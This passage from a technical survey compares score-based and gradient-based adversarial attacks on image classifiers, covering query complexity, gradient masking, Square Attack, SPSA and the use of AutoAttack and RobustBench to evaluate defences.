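If the best single rule works against one classifier in a million and κ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. With scores, the bound from the same argument would fall to one query, because a score rounded to six decimals has about a million possible values, or 20 bits.

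The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on the learning algorithm. In one test task, each class lies on one of two parallel line segments. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, has a boundary with many unrelated local bends, so reaching nearly the full adversarial risk takes a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. If the boundary is a straight line, the attacker can find two points on it by binary search, so the number of queries shouldn't grow with the training set.

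Głuch and Urbanke study a network with squared activations that separates two concentric spheres in d dimensions. They prove a lower bound on the number of queries that is proportional to d, but only for a simplified version of the network's errors. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with about d² parameters, which suggests that an attack with about d² queries should exist.

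Another of their theorems links query complexity to accuracy. Suppose a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most a, its adversarial risk is at least b, and its probability, over training sets, of being wrong at any given point near the data is at most Ca. The attacker then needs at least log₂(b/(3Ca)) queries. An earlier experiment on the sphere task, with d = 500, estimated an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and an adversarial risk of about one half. Even with C = 1, the lower bound for that classifier is only about 64 yes-or-no queries.

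In Głuch and Urbanke's theorems, the attacker makes one set of queries and must then perturb every example without further queries. The theorems therefore don't directly limit attacks such as Square Attack, which makes new queries for every image. Głuch and Urbanke mention the number of queries needed for a single given image as a separate question, which their theorems leave open.

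## How score-based attacks compare with attacks that have the true gradient

An attacker who has the target's weights usually needs less computation for each step, gets more images misclassified within a fixed budget and finds smaller perturbations. The size of these advantages depends on the classifier, and on some defended classifiers a score-based attack gets more images misclassified than PGD does.

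### Cost, success and perturbation size

A white-box attacker runs the image through the network (a forward pass), then applies the chain rule from the loss back to the pixels (a backward pass). The backward pass goes through each layer once and gives the slopes of the loss for all pixel values at once. A score-based attacker's query runs only the forward pass. The table compares 100 steps on an Inception v3 image.

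| Source of the gradient | Passes per step | Passes for 100 steps | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | 2 | 200 | 1 |
| 50 random directions, antithetic pairs | 100 | 10,000 | 0.014 |
| Symmetric difference for every value | 536,406 | 53.6 million | nearly 1 |

The 10,000 queries in the second row use up the usual query budget but make little progress. To first order, about 73 of these steps gain as much as one step along the true gradient, so all 100 gain less than two true-gradient steps would.

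A backward pass takes only slightly longer than a forward pass. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) timed attacks on a defended CIFAR-10 classifier. Their totals work out to 0.38 milliseconds per pass for Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and 0.35 milliseconds per query for Square Attack. An exact gradient step, which needs one forward and one backward pass, therefore took about as long as two queries.

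Score-based attacks succeed almost as often as white-box attacks on undefended classifiers when the perturbation bound is loose. With ε = 0.05, Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of ImageNet images, so a white-box attack could do at most 0.3 percentage points better. The difference is clearer on adversarially trained classifiers. The table gives the robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured, with Square Attack limited to 5,000 queries.

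| Adversarially trained classifier | Bound | No attack | Square Attack | Best single gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.1% | 53.1% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 90.8% | 80.9% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.4% | 46.8% | 27.7% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 55.3% | 46.6% | 28.3% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 98.5% | 88.6% | 90.6% |

On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ bound, Square Attack fooled the classifier on 26% of the images it had labelled correctly, while the gradient attack fooled it on 56%. The gradient attack also used less computation. It ran 100 steps toward each of nine wrong classes, for a total of at most 1,800 passes through the network.

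Score-based attacks need larger perturbations because their gradient estimates are poorly aligned with the true gradient. On a linear loss, a perturbation whose cosine with the gradient is 0.14 must be about seven times as long as the shortest one that works. ZOO's perturbations on Inception v3 were about three times as long as those of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack.

Attacks with a fixed bound, such as Square Attack, do not minimize the perturbation. An attacker who wants the smallest one has to repeat the attack with different bounds. Five rounds of binary search between 0 and 0.05 would locate the smallest workable bound to within about 0.0016, but each round could use a full budget of 10,000 queries, and any round whose bound was too small to succeed would do so.

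### How a loss can mislead the gradient

A white-box attacker can do anything a score-based attacker can, because they can compute the scores from the weights. If a score-based attack finds more adversarial images, the white-box attack was badly suited to that classifier. The usual reason is gradient masking, where the gradient at the image is a poor predictor of the loss farther away.

Suppose an attacker may change one pixel value by z, up to 0.05 either way, and the margin starts at 0.30. Here are two ways of masking the gradient:

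- Flat loss: the margin stays at 0.30 until z exceeds 0.02, then falls by 12 for each unit of z.
- Rippled loss: the margin is 0.30 − 8z + 0.01 · sin(1000z), with the angle in radians. It falls steadily overall, but with a fine ripple on top.

| Measurement | Flat loss | Rippled loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact slope at z = 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Symmetric difference, h = 0.001 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Symmetric difference, h = 0.03 | −2 | −8.3 |
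| Margin at z = +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

Raising the value by 0.05 fools the classifier in both cases. But PGD starting from the original image doesn't move on the flat loss, and its first step on the rippled loss goes in the wrong direction. Finite differences with a small h fail too, because they measure nearly the same slope. With h = 0.03, the query at z = +0.03 is beyond the flat part of the first loss, and the ripple on the second has little effect on the estimate.

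Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient, and it can jump across a flat region of the loss because it changes pixel values by up to 2ε at once. It can still fail if the low-loss region is too small for random squares to reach often, or if every candidate returns the same score.

PGD can also escape by starting from random points. On the flat loss, a start chosen uniformly at random between −0.05 and 0.05 lands on the falling part 30% of the time, so at least one of ten starts would land there with a probability of about 97%. Longer steps can also help. Croce and Hein found a few defended classifiers on which PGD worked best with a step of 2ε, and they liken PGD with this step to an informed random search. On most other classifiers, that step was much worse than shorter ones.

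Changing the loss is sometimes enough to make a gradient-based attack stronger than a score-based one. Because the cross-entropy gradient can vanish, Croce and Hein introduced a loss that divides the logit margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The same kind of ratio cancels out random logit scaling. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.5% robust accuracy and Square Attack left 35.8%. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the new loss reduced robust accuracy to zero, so the classifier's gradients were usable.

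### Square Attack on classifiers with masked gradients

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3, but they attacked it under ℓ2 bounds. Each black-box attack had 10,000 queries, and PGD had 1, 10 or 100 random starts. The table shows robust accuracy.

| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
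| PGD, 10 starts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandit | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At ε = 2.5, one run of Square Attack left 2.4% robust accuracy, while PGD left 36.0% after 100 starts. PGD's steady improvement with more starts is a sign of gradient masking, because its first start missed most of the adversarial images it eventually found. Luck doesn't explain Square Attack's lead, since its result varied by only about 1.4 percentage points over ten runs at ε = 2.

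SignHunter's result shows that avoiding gradients isn't enough by itself. SignHunter spreads an ℓ2 perturbation evenly, so with ε = 2.5 each of the 784 pixels changes by 2.5/28 ≈ 0.09. The classifier had been adversarially trained against changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. Square Attack can concentrate a perturbation of the same ℓ2 size on fewer pixels and change them by much more. The bandit attack, which estimates gradients from finite differences, slightly outperformed PGD with 100 starts at the two larger bounds, so estimated gradients don't always fail where exact ones do.

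Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked two defences that act on the logits during training. Clean logit pairing encourages similar logits for pairs of ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. The ℓ∞ bound was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. "Many starts" means 10,000 starts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Square Attack had a single run of up to 20,000 queries.

| Defence | PGD, 1 start | PGD, many starts | Bandit | SignHunter | Square Attack |
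|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

PGD with many starts did best on three of the four classifiers, so the gradient was still useful to an attacker with enough computing time. But 10,000 starts would take 20,000 passes even with one step each, as many as Square Attack's whole budget. Square Attack's practical advantage here is that it gets close to the right answer in one run.

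Square Attack, which uses only output scores, beat the gradient-based PGD by the widest margin on a defence that averages a classifier's outputs over points on spheres around the image. Under PGD, the defence's robust accuracy was 76.1% on ImageNet and 88.4% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Square Attack reduced these to 0.4% and 15.8%.

Square Attack also does well on MNIST classifiers whose robustness has held up. Under the ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, 50 runs of 20,000 queries lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' classifier to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best known white-box result. Those runs use up to a million queries per image, but Croce and Hein's single run of 5,000 queries had already lowered accuracy to 88.56%.

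Attacks that have the true gradient can do better than score-based attacks against randomized defences. On one randomized CIFAR-10 classifier, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each Auto-PGD step and 20 queries for each Square Attack proposal. Auto-PGD lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 48.8%, while Square Attack lowered it only to 78.6%, even with 1,000 proposals and 20,000 queries. Square Attack is a random search that has to detect whether changing one small patch helped, and the defence's noise can hide the effect.

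### Testing defences with random directions

Researchers were already using gradient-free attacks to test defences before Square Attack. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method from 1992. SPSA uses the same antithetic random-direction estimator as natural evolution strategies, but draws each entry of the direction as +1 or −1 instead of from a normal distribution.

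The difference between the two estimators hardly matters. On 100 ImageNet images with ε = 2/255 and batches of 2,048, both reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 2%, while ZOO, without its ImageNet accelerations, reduced it only to 43%.

Uesato and colleagues wanted the strongest possible test and did not try to save queries. They used 8,192 directions per step for up to 100 steps. At two queries per direction, as in their pseudocode, that would be as many as 1.6 million queries per image. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so when the loss is smooth, a gradient estimated from 8,192 independent directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the true gradient. The test is therefore much closer to white-box PGD than to an attack on a commercial service.

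They applied SPSA where gradients were unavailable or useless, and used white-box attacks elsewhere. The bounds were 2/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Accuracy in the earlier kind of test | Accuracy in the new test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 36% | about 1% | Gradient averaged over the random choices |
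| Denoising network, ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD through denoiser and classifier together |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

JPEG compression rounds values, so it has no useful gradient. PixelDefend uses an image generator to move each picture toward a more likely one before classifying it, and the gradient shrinks toward zero over the many steps this takes. SPSA avoids both problems by treating the whole system as one function. The PixelDefend figure comes from only 100 images because each attack took a lot of computation.

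A gradient-free attack is often unnecessary. Uesato and colleagues broke the other two defences with ordinary gradients by attacking the defended systems themselves, whereas earlier tests had attacked substitutes.

As a check on PGD, SPSA was also run against an adversarially trained classifier. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images, and the two attacks reached similar losses on almost every image. This is evidence against gradient masking, since SPSA, which uses finite changes to the input, found little that PGD had missed using the exact gradient. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check on another adversarially trained classifier, which had 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD.

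SPSA and PGD can give similar figures that are both well above the true robust accuracy, because both attacks can stop at the same suboptimal perturbation, especially if they follow the same loss. AutoAttack later found only 56.0% robust accuracy on a classifier from the same 2019 paper.

### Why AutoAttack includes Square Attack

AutoAttack combines Square Attack with two versions of Auto-PGD and with FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein included Square Attack because it uses no gradients and is unlikely to fail on the same classifiers as the other three.

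When the ensemble's attacks were tested on 49 classifiers, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 percentage points behind the best single attack, Square Attack was up to 70 points behind, and FAB was up to 59. The targeted Auto-PGD was never more than 12 points behind, so it is the safest choice when only one attack can be run.

Croce and Hein don't report how many images only Square Attack fooled, but their results give an upper limit: the robust accuracy under the strongest of the other three attacks minus the robust accuracy under all four. This limit is at most 0.3 percentage points on 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 8/255, and at most 2.2 on the rest. On the ImageNet classifier under the ℓ∞ bound, it is one image in 1,000. It reaches 5.6 points on MNIST, where Square Attack was the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine classifiers.

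The main exception is k-winners-take-all, a defence in which each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide to how they will change. The defence was originally reported to have 52.4% robust accuracy. The best gradient attack reduced this to 32.3%, Square Attack to 20.4% and the full ensemble to 18.5%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then reported 7.4% after running Square Attack from 30 random starts, so the ensemble's figure was more than twice the true robust accuracy.

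Melis and colleagues measured Square Attack's contribution to an ensemble of attacks, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and three adversarially trained classifiers. They ran it on the images that the other attacks had failed on. Under the ℓ∞ bound, in the runs without random starting points, all 1,845 attempts failed. Square Attack accounted for about half of the ensemble's passes and running time.

On a k-winners-take-all classifier, by contrast, Square Attack fooled 41–45% of the images that had survived the earlier attacks, depending on the settings, and lowered robust accuracy by about ten percentage points. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks unless one suspects gradient masking. But Square Attack is one of the best ways to discover masking in the first place. Running it on a hundred surviving images would be a compromise that needs little computation and would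 very probably have exposed this defence.

### Square Attack in current benchmarks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. AutoAttack runs Square Attack last, on images for which the gradient attacks failed. If Square Attack then lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, the software warns that the result may be unreliable and that the classifier may need an attack designed for it. When the RobustBench paper came out, the leaderboard had more than 120 evaluations, and only the k-winners-take-all classifier had a warning.

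Such warnings are rare partly because of RobustBench's entry rules, which exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with random outputs, and those that solve an optimization problem for every image. Croce and colleagues argue that these designs usually make standard attacks fail rather than making the classifier robust, and that gradient-free attacks are too weak to replace gradient attacks in a standard test. The leaderboard therefore leaves out many of the classifiers on which Square Attack would be most useful, and uses the attack mainly to trigger these warnings.

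AutoAttack remains in wide use. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 RobustBench classifiers using their AutoAttack scores. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier under the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 had 93.6% ordinary accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it.

AutoAttack is too strong to show much difference between undefended image classifiers. It left nearly all of those in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) below 10% accuracy, so the paper used a simpler test to compare classifiers.

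Most work on faster robustness tests has returned to using gradients. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an attack that loosens the perturbation bound and then restores it. On 105 robust classifiers, the attack succeeded more often than AutoAttack and cut the time for forward passes by a factor of 38 and for backward passes by a factor of 16. Such a test could still overestimate the robustness of a classifier with masked gradients.

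Some researchers now report Square Attack results separately. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) tests its classifiers with PGD, AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks, and Square Attack on its own. Readers can then see whether the gradient-free attack did better than the gradient-based ones, which they couldn't tell from a single combined score.
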